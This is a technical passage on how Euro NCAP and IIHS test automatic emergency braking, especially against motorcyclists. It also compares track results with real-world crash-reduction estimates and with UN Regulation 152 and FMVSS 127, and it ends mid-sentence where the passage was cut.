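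Each cell in the test grid is a combination of two speeds, or of a speed and an overlap. The basic cells form the standard range, which is worth 80 percent of the points. An extended range adds difficult overlaps and other speeds. In the standard junction tests, three parked vehicles hide the crossing car or motorcyclist until late, and the laboratory chooses at random which side the target comes from.

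### One run towards a motorcyclist

Suppose the laboratory tests a car at 60 km/h against a stationary motorcyclist in the middle of its path. The motorcyclist is a soft dummy on a dummy motorcycle. The laboratory loads the empty car with 200 kg, including the driver and instruments, beds in the brakes with a series of hard stops and sets AEB to its middle sensitivity. The track is dry and has enough grip for the car to brake at roughly 9 m/s².

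The run officially starts 4 seconds before the projected impact, when the car is 67 metres away. From then until the car reacts, its speed must stay between 60 and 61 km/h and its path within 5 centimetres of the planned line. Once AEB has cut the car's speed by 5 km/h, the driver or a robot releases the accelerator. Nobody touches the brake pedal. The run ends when the car stops or reaches the dummy. Contact occurs when a line drawn around the front of the car meets an imaginary box around the dummy. The car's speed at that moment determines the colour of the cell.

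| Colour | Speed at contact | Score for the cell | How late the brakes can come on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No contact | 1 | Not late |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 0.75 | 0.03 seconds |
| Orange | 10–20 km/h | 0.5 | 0.10 seconds |
| Brown | 20–30 km/h | 0.25 | 0.23 seconds |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | 0 | Later still |

The last column is calculated for the brakes assumed earlier, with which a car travelling at 60 km/h must start braking at least 1.17 seconds before the projected impact to avoid a collision. The braking times that earn full marks and no marks differ by less than a quarter of a second. The car described earlier, which brakes 1 second before the projected impact and hits at 26 km/h, would earn a quarter of the full score.

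At 60 km/h and above, the carmaker can have the warning tested instead. A robot presses the brake pedal 1.2 seconds after the warning sounds, hard enough to slow the car at about 4 m/s², as a startled but moderate driver might. To stop from 60 km/h at that rate, the car has to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact, so the warning must come 3.3 seconds before impact unless the car adds braking force. AEB can start braking 2 seconds later than that. A warning that early would often annoy drivers who had already seen the motorcycle, so AEB is the better way to earn these points if the car can manage it.

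Euro NCAP averages the scores of all the standard cells in a scenario and scales the result. For the stationary motorcyclist, the standard range is worth 1.2 points. The extended range can add as much as 0.15 points. Every colour except red counts as a success in the extended range, but a car must succeed in at least half of those cells to earn any points for it. Variations in the test conditions can add another 0.15.

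Some tests give no partial credit for slowing down. When the test car turns across a motorcyclist's path or meets one at a junction, any contact scores zero. These two tests account for 12.5 of the 16 motorcyclist points. The strict rule suits them because a motorcyclist who rides into the side of a slow car may be hurt by the motorcycle's own speed. In the head-on tests, where the other car keeps coming, the score depends on how much the test car slows down.

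### How the maker's predictions are checked

The stationary motorcyclist test alone has 40 combinations of speed and overlap, and a laboratory can't drive every combination in every scenario for every car. The carmaker therefore predicts the colour of each cell before testing starts, and the laboratory checks a random sample. For most scenarios, the sample is three cells from the standard range and two from the extended range. For the standard crossing tests, it is five cells. The sample excludes cells that the carmaker has marked red.

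A carmaker can support its prediction with simulations that meet Euro NCAP's rules or submit it without evidence. If a scenario is tested in three runs and the prediction has no evidence, one failure cuts the standard score for the scenario to 67 percent and two failures cut it to zero. If simulations support the prediction, the carmaker keeps 33 percent after two failures. The comparison between prediction and test result allows a tolerance of 2 km/h, so a car that touches the dummy at 1.5 km/h can still match a green prediction. After a failed run, the carmaker can pay for two more, and the car must pass both.

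The scheme gives makers little reason to exaggerate, though a single published score can still be too high by luck. Suppose a maker marks every cell green although a third of them are really red. There is about a 30 percent chance that all three random runs succeed, which would give the maker full marks. Averaged over all outcomes, however, it would get only 59 percent of the points, compared with 67 percent if it marked those cells red. With simulated predictions, the two strategies have the same expected score.

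The checks are weakest at high speed. Laboratories do not normally run tests that would overload the moving platforms carrying the dummies or endanger people and equipment. These include every head-on collision, a motorcyclist braking from more than 80 km/h, and junction tests with a target faster than 60 km/h. Instead, the manufacturer must supply simulations or its own track data for cases that Euro NCAP selects at random. Euro NCAP can still order a physical test, but a claim that AEB can handle a motorcyclist braking from 120 km/h will usually rest on the manufacturer's own evidence.

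### Robustness variations

A system tuned to a dummy that always stands square to the car might fail when the dummy stands at an angle. Euro NCAP therefore adds variations to the tests, which it calls robustness layers. It may turn a stationary motorcyclist by up to 20 degrees, make a motorcyclist ahead brake 2 m/s² harder or more gently, or change the gap by half a second. The laboratory picks one variation at random for each scenario and applies it to all the standard runs in that scenario. If the result is worse than predicted, the maker loses credit for the variation, and the laboratory repeats the run without it to determine the basic score. If a car fails a variation in two scenarios with the same kind of target, it is treated as failing that variation in every scenario with that kind of target.

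In one variation, a test driver replaces the robots, taking over the accelerator 8 seconds before impact and the steering 4 seconds before. The driver then looks at a phone or the car's screen while keeping the car steady. Small steering corrections can make a car hold back the brakes, and this variation checks for that problem, which Cellina and colleagues avoided in their track tests.

Other variations affect what the sensors can detect. They include rain, low sun, darkness, other types of motorcycle such as mopeds, and a car standing beside or in front of the motorcyclist. For these variations, the maker normally submits data from real roads, and the laboratory checks only some of them, on request.

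Euro NCAP awards very few points for these variations. It divides the robustness points for a scenario equally among the variations that apply, so the eight variations for the stationary motorcyclist share 0.15 points. Across all four motorcyclist scenarios, AEB that works in the dark earns about 0.2 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, while the night tests with pedestrians are worth about 3.4. The star rating therefore gives carmakers almost no incentive to make AEB detect motorcyclists at night.

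### When steering counts

In the extended range, the scoring gives credit to a car that avoids the target by steering automatically within its own lane. The car must check for free space, and brake or give a warning if there is none.

The other option is emergency steering support, which strengthens a swerve the driver has begun. For a stationary motorcyclist, it counts from 60 km/h. If the motorcyclist is near the edge of the car's path, the car must pass without leaving its lane. If the motorcyclist is nearer the middle, the car may move partly into the next lane, provided it can check that the lane is free. In both cases, the support must be enough to avoid the collision completely.

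Neither system has a standard test. The manufacturer explains how its system works and proposes a test method, which the laboratory then carries out. Steering results are therefore harder to compare between cars than braking results. The options change little at town speeds, because a car approaching a stationary motorcyclist below 60 km/h still has to brake in the standard tests.

### How motorcyclists entered the tests

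Euro NCAP announced five stars for the Tesla Model Y on 7 September 2022 in *Asian Newcomers Make Strong Safety Debut, but Model Y Steals the Show* (2022). The data sheet, *Tesla Model Y* (2022), gives the car 98 percent for "Safety Assist", the part of the old rating that covered driver assistance, and 82 percent for protecting vulnerable road users.

The Federation of European Motorcyclists' Associations (FEMA) objected within weeks, calling the 98 percent "remarkable at least" and pointing to two motorcyclists killed that July in American crashes with Teslas (FEMA, 2022). According to ETSC's *Questions raised over safety ratings of vehicle safety systems that don’t recognise motorcyclists* (2022), FEMA mainly complained that nobody had tested whether the Model Y detected motorcyclists. Euro NCAP denied that its tests were inadequate, the motorcycling site Bennetts reported. Several meetings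 followed, and by November FEMA's *New Euro NCAP Vision 2030 includes motorcycles* (2022) had reported plans to include motorcycles in the testing of automated cars.

FEMA was right about the gap, but its objection probably did not close it. The Australasian rating programme ANCAP bases its protocols on Euro NCAP's. The version history in ANCAP's *AEB / LSS Vulnerable Road User Systems* shows that its protocol included motorcyclist scenarios for 2023 by July 2021, more than a year before the Model Y result. The car received its rating a few months before the new tests began. FEMA was also worried about Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and tests of AEB alone cannot show how well a car detects motorcyclists while Autopilot is in use.

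| Motorcyclist scenario | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary ahead | 10–60 km/h, middle of the car only | 10–80 km/h, five positions |
| Braking ahead | 50 km/h, gap of 12 or 40 metres | 30–130 km/h, gap of 1 second |
| Oncoming while the car turns | Car at 10–20 km/h, motorcycle at 30–60 | Car at 10–25 km/h, motorcycle at 30–80 |
| Crossing at a junction | Not tested | Both at 20–80 km/h, without the fastest pairs |

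The 2023 tests also covered a car drifting out of its lane towards an oncoming or overtaking motorcyclist. These scenarios mainly test lane keeping, which has its own part of the crash avoidance stage in 2026. All the motorcyclist tests in the earlier protocol took place by day.

The new junction test is the most valuable addition because it requires the car to detect a narrow, partly hidden vehicle approaching from the side. Still, FEMA's complaint about the stars remains partly valid. A car that failed every frontal test with a motorcyclist would lose 16 points and could still score 84 in crash avoidance, above even the 2027 minimum for five stars. It would need nearly perfect results elsewhere, which is unlikely for a car that bad at detecting motorcycles. But in 2026, when the minimum is 70, a car could fail all of those tests, lose another 14 points, and still meet the minimum.

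### Needless braking and bad weather

The track conditions are close to ideal. Euro NCAP requires a dry surface, no rain or snow and visibility of more than a kilometre, and laboratories may not drive towards a low sun. The rules also exclude bridges, overhead signs and highly reflective surfaces. These restrictions make results repeatable, but they also remove things that can cause false activations, so a system that wrongly braked under every motorway bridge could still score very well.

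The rating deals with false activations in other ways, none of which measures how often they occur. Euro NCAP's scoring rules for head-on tests require a maker to explain how it keeps false activations rare if its car slows by more than 35 km/h from a test speed of 40 km/h or above. Euro NCAP may then run tests in which the car should not brake. Its testers also watch for false activations when they drive the cars on public roads, and in extreme cases Euro NCAP can withhold the star rating.

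Road drives can expose a badly tuned system, but they are too short to expose a moderately bad one. Measuring its rate of false activations takes data from large fleets. The drive that checks speed-limit displays covers at least 2,000 km. If a car brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km on average, testers have about a 98 percent chance of completing that distance without a false activation. Yet a million such cars, each driven 10,000 km a year, would produce 100,000 false activations annually.

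The protocol also lets cars adjust AEB to the driver. If a camera shows that the driver is paying attention, the car may warn later, and in the extended range it may do nothing. The laboratory assesses such a car with a distracted driver or with the camera covered. Adjusting to the driver is a sensible way to reduce needless interventions, but the published result can describe a more sensitive system than an attentive driver normally gets.

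### Whether the automation is switched on

In the frontal collision tests, a driver or robots control the car, so the results measure AEB without driving automation. The star rating also includes tests with automation switched on, described in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026). In these tests, adaptive cruise control is active and, if the car has it, steering assistance keeps the car in its lane. The car approaches stationary cars at up to 130 km/h and stationary motorcyclists at up to 90 km/h. Only braking of up to about 5 m/s² counts, so these tests measure comfort braking and exclude the harder braking that AEB adds.

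The two systems work together only in Euro NCAP's grading of assisted driving on motorways and roads between towns. Euro NCAP keeps this grading separate from the star rating because buyers often pay extra for assisted driving systems. How well an assisted driving system monitors and cooperates with the driver can affect the star rating, but whether it avoids a collision in the assisted driving grading does not.

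This makes it difficult to use Euro NCAP results for the test floor, which calls for the same run with the automation off and on. For a stationary motorcyclist on a straight road, the published speeds overlap only at 60, 70 and 80 km/h. Even at those speeds, the test with the automation on adds a car beside or just in front of the motorcyclist, which makes the motorcycle harder to pick out. If the tested car stops in the AEB test but not with the automation on, the cause could be the automation or the extra car. A pass with the automation on also doesn't show that the driving software detected the motorcyclist, since AEB may have done the braking.

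The AEB tests and the assisted driving grading cannot be compared at junctions. The grading covers vehicles ahead in the lane, vehicles that cut in and vehicles that move aside to reveal another, but it has no collision test in which a motorcyclist crosses the car's path or approaches while the car turns. Those situations carry more than three quarters of the motorcyclist points in the AEB tests. Euro NCAP therefore does not repeat its most heavily weighted motorcyclist tests with the automation on, even for supervised systems that drivers also use in towns, such as Tesla FSD (Supervised).

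## The IIHS tests and what emergency braking prevents on the road

IIHS tests AEB in far fewer situations than Euro NCAP does. In its front crash prevention tests, the car approaches a stationary vehicle from behind or meets a pedestrian, and no other vehicle crosses its path or turns in front of it. However, researchers have used large US databases of police crash reports to estimate how many crashes AEB prevents. The crash-rate floor depends on those estimates, because track tests alone cannot measure how often people crash in cars with AEB.

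### The first test and the carmakers' pledge

From 2013 to 2022, IIHS ran its vehicle-to-vehicle test at 20 and 40 km/h (12 and 25 mph). A technician drove towards a soft target shaped like the back of a car without braking. Under the scoring described in IIHS's *Original front crash prevention*, the car earned points for how much it slowed down and for having forward collision warning. By the end of 2022, every car tested was earning the top rating, "superior". The test no longer helped buyers choose between cars, so IIHS dropped it. According to IIHS's *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Front Crash Prevention 2.0 Test Protocol* (2025), the test's two scenarios also matched less than 3 percent of the police-reported rear-end crashes that AEB might prevent.

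The same test set the standard for the 2016 pledge that IIHS and NHTSA brokered with twenty carmakers. The carmakers promised to put AEB on at least 95 percent of their vehicles rated at up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) fully loaded by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) by 2026. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that they have all now done so. Stellantis, the last to finish, fitted AEB to every vehicle in the heavier class that it built in the year to August 2026.

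The pledge requires only modest braking. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of the two old tests, or by 5 mph in both. It can therefore qualify even if a car approaching a stationary one at 25 mph hits it at 15 mph (24 km/h). Slowing by that much takes full braking over only the last four and a half metres. Many current systems do much better than the pledge requires.

The 95 percent target also applied to a maker's whole range, with no separate target for heavy vehicles. General Motors fulfilled the pledge, but IIHS (2026) found in October that two of its vans, the Chevrolet Express 2500 and the GMC Savana 2500, still come without AEB.

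### A stationary car, a motorcycle and a trailer

IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024. Its researchers had estimated that higher speeds, together with motorcycle and lorry targets, would make the test relevant to 36 percent of police-reported rear-end crashes and 43 percent of fatal ones.

The test car now approaches a soft car, a soft motorcycle and a real semitrailer, all stationary, at 50, 60 and 70 km/h (31, 37 and 43 mph). The car and motorcycle targets are placed first in the centre of the lane and then to one side by a quarter of the test car's width, or 45 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide. IIHS chooses the side at random. A person drives, staying within 1 km/h of the set speed and, as in the Dutch track tests, steering as little as possible.

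The engineers make three valid runs at each speed and average the results. A car must slow by at least 39 km/h on average to go on to the next speed. For example, a car that slows from 50 to 11 km/h before hitting the target may continue, but one that hits it at 15 km/h may not. If a car falls short, the engineers test only its warning at the remaining speeds. In these runs, the driver swerves away when the warning sounds, or 1.75 seconds before impact if it hasn't sounded by then. With the semitrailer, the engineers always test only the warning. A perfect score therefore shows that a car warns its driver about a stationary lorry, but not whether it would brake for one.

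A warning gets credit in the IIHS test if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before impact. With the brakes assumed earlier, a car at 70 km/h must begin full braking about 1.3 seconds before impact, so the driver has 0.8 seconds to look up and react. At 50 km/h the driver has 1.1 seconds. Both are short times for someone reading a message, so the warning is a poor substitute for AEB at the higher speeds.

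An average speed reduction of 39 km/h earns one point, 49 km/h earns two, 59 km/h three and 69 km/h four. Avoiding the target therefore earns two, three and four points at the three test speeds, from slowest to fastest. Each timely warning earns one point, or two when the target is the semitrailer.

| Target | Points for braking | Points for warnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 18 | 6 | 24 |
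| Motorcycle | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Semitrailer | Not tested | 6 | 6 |
| All | 36 | 18 | 54 |

A car needs 49 points for a "good" rating, 37 for "acceptable" and 25 for "marginal"; below that it is rated "poor". Motorcycles count for much more in this rating than in Euro NCAP's. A car that warns in time in every IIHS run and stops for every car, but never brakes for a motorcycle, would score 36, one point short of "acceptable". IIHS (2026) announced in March that its top award, Top Safety Pick+, requires at least an acceptable rating starting this year. The lesser award, Top Safety Pick, has no such requirement, and the 2026–27 Nissan Kicks won it in October with a marginal rating.

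The test has some of the same gaps as Euro NCAP's. IIHS runs it on a straight, dry road in daylight, with the sun well above the horizon. The protocol includes no runs in which the car should not react, so a system that brakes needlessly loses no points.

### How cars did against the motorcycle target

In April 2024, IIHS (2024) rated only one of the first ten cars, all small SUVs, as good, with two acceptable, three marginal and four poor. The table gives the approximate average speed at which each car hit the centred targets, calculated from the speed reductions in those results. A zero means the car stopped in time.

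| Small SUV (2023–24) | Rating | Car target: impact from 50 / 60 / 70 km/h | Motorcycle target: impact from 50 / 60 / 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru Forester | Good | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 19 |
| Honda CR-V | Acceptable | 0 / 0 / nearly 0 | 0 / 0 / 27 |
| Toyota RAV4 | Acceptable | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| Ford Escape | Marginal | 0 / 7 / 30 | 0 / 15 / 31 |
| Hyundai Tucson | Marginal | 0 / 0 / 23 | 0 / 0 / 23 |
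| Jeep Compass | Marginal | 0 / 0 / 0 | 15 / 15 / 36 |
| Chevrolet Equinox | Poor | 19 / 39 / not tested | 31 / not tested |
| Mazda CX-5 | Poor | 0 / 9 / 31 | 48 / not tested |
| Mitsubishi Outlander | Poor | 0 / 26 / 44 | 24 / 39 / not tested |
| Volkswagen Taos | Poor | 7 / 21 / 46 | 50 / not tested |

No car avoided the motorcycle at 70 km/h, and only half avoided it at 50. Even the Forester was still moving at 19 km/h when it hit the motorcycle in the centre of the lane, and at about 23 km/h when the motorcycle was to one side. Under the current points table, the Forester loses five points for those two results, which leaves it with 49, the minimum for a good rating. A car can therefore earn a good rating without stopping for motorcyclists at every speed tested.

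The Mazda is the most telling case because, from 50 km/h, it stopped for the car but slowed by only about 1 mph for the motorcycle. Its brakes and the distance it needed to stop were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how its sensors and software handled the narrower target.

David Kidd of IIHS and researchers from Canada's transport ministry had already found that problem in other cars. They drove five 2021–22 models, all rated superior in the old test, towards 19 vehicles and dummy targets at about 50 to 70 km/h. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that the cars warned their drivers in about nine of ten runs towards the standard car target, but in only about seven of ten towards the two motorcycle targets. They warned in fewer than eight of ten runs towards a school bus, a fire engine, a tractor-trailer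 and a lone trailer. Kidd thinks that cameras and radar find a motorcycle's small, narrow shape harder to identify, and that the software has trouble with the dimensions of very large vehicles. The figures cover only warnings, so they don't show how often the cars would have braked.

Carmakers improved quickly once IIHS began publishing ratings. According to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of the next 30 vehicles tested were rated good or acceptable. Those rated good stopped for the car target in every run and for the motorcycle in most. Those rated acceptable all hit the motorcycle in the 70 km/h tests, some while still moving at more than 40 km/h. Every vehicle rated poor hit it in the 50 km/h tests. By March 2026, more than 77 percent of the 2026 models tested were rated good or acceptable.

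In the latest round for passenger cars, which IIHS (2026) published on 22 October, three of the five vehicles rated in this test were good: the Audi Q3 and two versions of the new RAV4. The Kicks was marginal and the Chevrolet Trailblazer poor. Commercial vehicles did much worse. In the first IIHS ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, released two weeks earlier, seven of the 11 vehicles were poor. Several neither warned nor slowed in most of the runs towards the motorcycle. The only one rated good was a large van, the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500.

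An automated version of the Mazda could approach a stationary motorcyclist at 50 km/h, hit them, and still do no worse than its own AEB. Using a car's own AEB as the minimum standard therefore protects motorcyclists only if that AEB detects them. For motorcycles, it makes more sense to use the AEB of a good-rated car as the minimum.

### The pedestrian test

IIHS has tested pedestrian AEB since 2019 and later added night tests. In the test scenarios, an adult or a child crosses the road, or an adult walks along the lane. IIHS runs the night tests with low beams and again with high beams because some vehicles do substantially worse with low beams.

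The vans and pickups did better in this test than in the vehicle-to-vehicle test, but several had more trouble with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. Sometimes the system detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS suspects the tall bonnets are the cause, because the sensors sit near the rear-view mirror and the bonnet can hide a short child from them.

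### Counting crashes that did not happen

Nobody records the crashes that AEB prevents, so researchers have to compare cars that have AEB with cars that don't. But cars with AEB also tend to be newer and more expensive, and people may drive them differently.

Cicchino and Kidd (2023), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, compared crashes per registered car for model years 2016 to 2020, using police reports from 18 states. They included only models on which AEB and forward collision warning were either standard or unavailable, so they always knew whether a car had them. Cars without the systems ran into the back of another passenger vehicle 371 times per 100,000 registered cars a year, and cars with them 141 times, which is 62 percent less often. Part of that gap was due to factors other than AEB. After adjusting for the state, the year, and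 the car's make, age, class and engine type, they put the reduction at 53 percent.

The other approach needs no registration figures. In a rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck. AEB helps a car avoid striking, but should make little difference to how often somebody else runs into the back of it. The number of times that cars are struck can therefore stand in for how much they drive in traffic. Researchers call this quasi-induced exposure. The formula is

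reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) uses this method. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, nine of which supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. Police reports from 16 states included 115,248 striking and 364,432 struck cars with AEB, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB, the ratio was 0.76. The ratio was therefore 58 percent lower with AEB, or 49 percent lower after adjustment for the driver, the weather, the road and the type of car.

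The PARTS method overstates the benefit of AEB if the system brakes so hard that the driver behind cannot stop, because those crashes add to the count of struck cars. Counting crashes per registered car avoids that error but does not account for how far or how carefully people drive. The two methods have different flaws and different sponsors, since insurers fund IIHS and carmakers help direct PARTS, but both show a reduction of about half. Half is therefore a reasonable figure to use for rear-end crashes.

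Both estimates cover AEB and forward collision warning together. They classify cars by installed equipment, so the PARTS data may include drivers who had switched AEB off. Including them is appropriate for the crash-rate floor, which concerns how often people in equipped cars crash, whatever settings they use.

The figure also shows that a comparison with "average" drivers can easily make automation look better than it is. Cicchino and Kidd cite an estimate that 28 percent of registered American passenger vehicles had front crash prevention in 2022. If these cars drove as much as the others and struck vehicles ahead half as often, the average car struck vehicles ahead 14 percent less often than a car without AEB. An automated car would then have to strike them about 42 percent less often than the average car of 2022 to match a car with AEB.

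### Newer cars do somewhat better

PARTS put the reduction at 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent for 2021 to 2023, an improvement too large to be chance. The improvement is still modest compared with the progress in track tests, though the crash data end in 2023, before IIHS published the first ratings from its harder test.

The newest estimates are also harder to make. More than 90 percent of 2023 models had AEB, according to PARTS, so there are few similar cars without it for comparison. New cars also crash less for other reasons, and the analysts subtracted an adjustment from model year 2020 onwards to avoid crediting AEB with that difference. The accuracy of the 52 percent estimate depends partly on that adjustment.

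PARTS's more recent *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers the same model years but looks at crashes in which someone was hurt. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, reports significant reductions in these crashes with both AEB and pedestrian AEB, and larger reductions with newer AEB.

### Crashes with motorcycles and trucks

Cicchino and Kidd mainly asked whether AEB works as well when the vehicle ahead is a truck or a motorcycle. The table gives their estimated reductions in rear-end crashes, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

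| Vehicle struck | All crashes | Crashes with any injury | Crashes with a death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 53.4% (52.6–54.2) | 57.6% (56.2–58.9) | 51.4% (42.7–58.8) |
| Medium or heavy truck | 38.4% (33.5–43.0) | 43.7% (35.3–51.0) | 49.3% (28.2–64.3) |
| Motorcycle | 41.0% (26.7–52.5) | 45.7% (30.4–57.7) | 61.6% (34.1–77.6) |

AEB helps motorcyclists, though less than it helps people in cars. The motorcycle estimate for all crashes has a wide interval because it is based on 142 crashes by cars with the systems and 360 by cars without them. PARTS also found a weaker effect when the struck vehicle was a motorcycle, a bus or a truck.

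In the most serious crashes the order seems to reverse, with the largest reduction for motorcycles. But that figure is based on only 66 crashes, and the differences between the three types of vehicle could easily be due to chance. The data are too limited to show either that AEB protects motorcyclists best in these crashes or that it fails to protect them.

Cicchino and Kidd estimate that if every car had AEB that prevented crashes with trucks and motorcycles as effectively as crashes with other cars, it would prevent 5,500 more truck crashes and 500 more motorcycle crashes each year. They cannot tell how much of the shortfall with trucks is due to poor detection, because trucks spend more of their time on motorways, where higher speeds make crashes harder for AEB to prevent.

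Rear-end crashes kill more than 200 American motorcyclists a year, but they are a small part of the danger cars pose to motorcyclists. Earlier IIHS work, cited by Cicchino and Kidd, found that front crash prevention could address at most 12 percent of two-vehicle crashes between a car and a motorcycle. In over a quarter of two-vehicle motorcycle crashes, the other vehicle turned left across the motorcycle's path. The IIHS test does not include this situation, while Euro NCAP gives it a large share of the motorcyclist points.

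### Why results on the track and the road differ

By 2022 nearly all cars were passing the old IIHS test, but AEB was preventing about half of the rear-end crashes on the road, so the test overstated how reliable AEB was. The test also understated the range of situations in which AEB worked, because AEB was preventing many crashes at speeds above the test's top speed.

Much of the lost reliability comes from conditions that the track tests exclude. PARTS found AEB less effective in the dark, in bad weather or on wet roads, on curves and at junctions. More surprisingly, AEB prevented a smaller share of crashes on roads with lower speed limits, although it should physically work better at low speed. One possible reason is that speed limits are a poor guide to closing speed, since vehicles on fast roads often close on slower ones gradually. Roads with low limits also have more junctions, and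 PARTS examined each factor separately, so the apparent effect of one may be due to the other.

Road results also depend on what the driver does, whereas in the track tests nobody touches the brake and the car does all the braking. Many drivers on the road brake late or too weakly, and a warning or some extra braking force may be enough to prevent the crash. Others override the system by steering or accelerating at the wrong moment.

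The IIHS tests also give credit for partial success. A car that slows from 70 to 15 km/h before impact earns two of the four braking points, but the impact still counts as a crash in police reports. The figure for all crashes therefore leaves out some of AEB's benefit, which may be why Cicchino and Kidd found larger reductions for crashes with injuries.

The gap is widest for pedestrians. PARTS estimates that pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles by only 9 percent, with an interval from 3 to 14. These crashes include cyclists and people in wheelchairs, and they happen in many more ways than the few that IIHS tests. Braking that slows the car without stopping it also reduces this count less, because a pedestrian hit at 10 km/h instead of 40 may still be injured. Even so, the 9 percent estimate is a reason not to treat a good pedestrian rating as proof that a car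 will usually stop. A supervised or automated car that only matched AEB at preventing pedestrian crashes would be a small improvement on cars without AEB.

Passing one set of scenarios can also be a poor predictor of performance in a slightly different one. When AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested four 2026 models at junctions, AEB prevented the collisions in the standard scenarios. But three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path, as the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026.

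Track results carry over to the road to some extent. Heavy pickups do badly in IIHS tests, and PARTS found AEB less effective in full-size pickups and in heavier vehicles generally. PARTS also compared crash records with NHTSA test results, including those from a test in which a car at 45 mph comes up behind another doing 20 mph. Models that failed prevented fewer rear-end crashes than the average for AEB. The comparison is rough, because models with no test result did better than average, and nobody knows how they would have scored. But it supports treating a failure on the track as evidence of a real weakness, whether AEB or driving automation is in control.

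## What the law requires of emergency braking and of automated driving

A carmaker may sell a car that does badly in the Euro NCAP and IIHS tests, but not one that fails a legal minimum. The two main legal minimums for AEB are UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, and the American standard FMVSS 127. Neither tests braking for motorcycles. Regulators judge automated driving against a competent and careful human driver, who does better than AEB in some emergencies and worse in others.

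### The UN minimum

UN Regulation 152 sets out how AEB must perform before a car or van can be approved. It came into force on 22 January 2020, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152*. Each country decides whether to make AEB compulsory, according to the Spanish text in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. The European Union has required AEB on all new cars since July 2024.

The regulation requires AEB to respond to vehicles ahead at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. Up to about 40 km/h, a car approaching a stationary one on a good dry road must avoid hitting it. Above that speed, the regulation permits a collision but limits the impact speed.

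| Speed of the car | Highest permitted impact speed | Latest start of braking before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0 | 0.86 s |
| 45 km/h | 15 km/h | 0.86 s |
| 50 km/h | 25 km/h | 0.82 s |
| 55 km/h | 30 km/h | 0.84 s |
| 60 km/h | 35 km/h | 0.85 s |

The values in the last column, calculated for the brakes assumed earlier, hardly change with speed. A car that always starts braking 0.86 seconds before impact meets every limit in the table. By then a driver can usually no longer avoid the collision by steering, so the limits don't require braking any earlier than Seiniger argued regulators should.

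Regulation 152 does not require AEB to work above 60 km/h. A car could approach a stationary queue at 110 km/h with its AEB inactive and still comply. The Dutch track tests showed that many cars do much better than the regulation requires.

The regulation covers emergency braking for cars, pedestrians and bicycles. The Australian Government's draft, which follows the UN text, lists the same three in its statement of purpose. A carmaker can therefore get approval for AEB that doesn't respond to motorcycles. In most of the world, the pressure on carmakers to detect motorcyclists comes from voluntary ratings.

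In January 2026, GRVA, the UN's working party on automated vehicles, discussed how to make AEB more reliable, after a workshop that France had organised earlier that month (GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026)). Germany and Japan proposed the group that is now revising Regulation 152, and GRVA approved it (GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS* (2026)).

### The American minimum

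FMVSS 127 is far more demanding. It applies to passenger cars, vans, pickups and small buses of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) fully loaded. NHTSA wrote it because the carmakers' 2016 pledge covered only low speeds, while the vast majority of deaths and injuries in these crashes happen above 40 km/h. The agency expects the standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

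| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which AEB must work for a vehicle ahead | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
| Speeds at which it must work for a pedestrian | 20–60 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Must avoid a stationary car | Up to about 40 km/h | Up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Pedestrian tests in the dark | No | Yes |
| Bicycle tests | Yes | No |
| Motorcycle tests | No | No |

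The often-quoted 90 mph comes from the 145 km/h limit. This is an equipment requirement: the car must have AEB that brakes at that speed when a collision is imminent, but it need not stop in time. Carmakers asked for definitions of "operate" and "imminent", but NHTSA (2024) declined to add either because it considered the definition of AEB and plain meaning sufficient. Between 100 and 145 km/h, the standard therefore requires some braking but sets no limit on the impact speed.

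The standard's demanding requirements are in its track tests. In one, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h without any manual braking. To avoid contact, it has to start braking 1.48 seconds before impact, when the driver could still steer clear, compared with 0.86 seconds under the UN limits. In tests at 80 to 100 km/h, a robot presses the brake pedal, and the car has to add any braking force still needed to avoid contact.

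In another test, both cars travel at 80 km/h with as little as 12 metres between them, a gap of about half a second. The car in front then brakes. If it slows at 5 m/s², the following car has about 1.2 seconds from that moment to begin full braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation singled out this test as one that cars had difficulty passing.

NHTSA requires cars to avoid contact in every test run. The Alliance wanted a rule such as five successes in seven because results vary, and noted that three cars in NHTSA's research differed by at least 0.15 seconds in when they began to brake. NHTSA refused. A car that avoids the target in 95 percent of runs would almost always pass a five-in-seven rule, but it has a 30 percent chance of hitting the target at least once in seven runs and so failing NHTSA's test. NHTSA's rule is better for pedestrians, though it forces carmakers to design in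 a larger margin, which means braking earlier.

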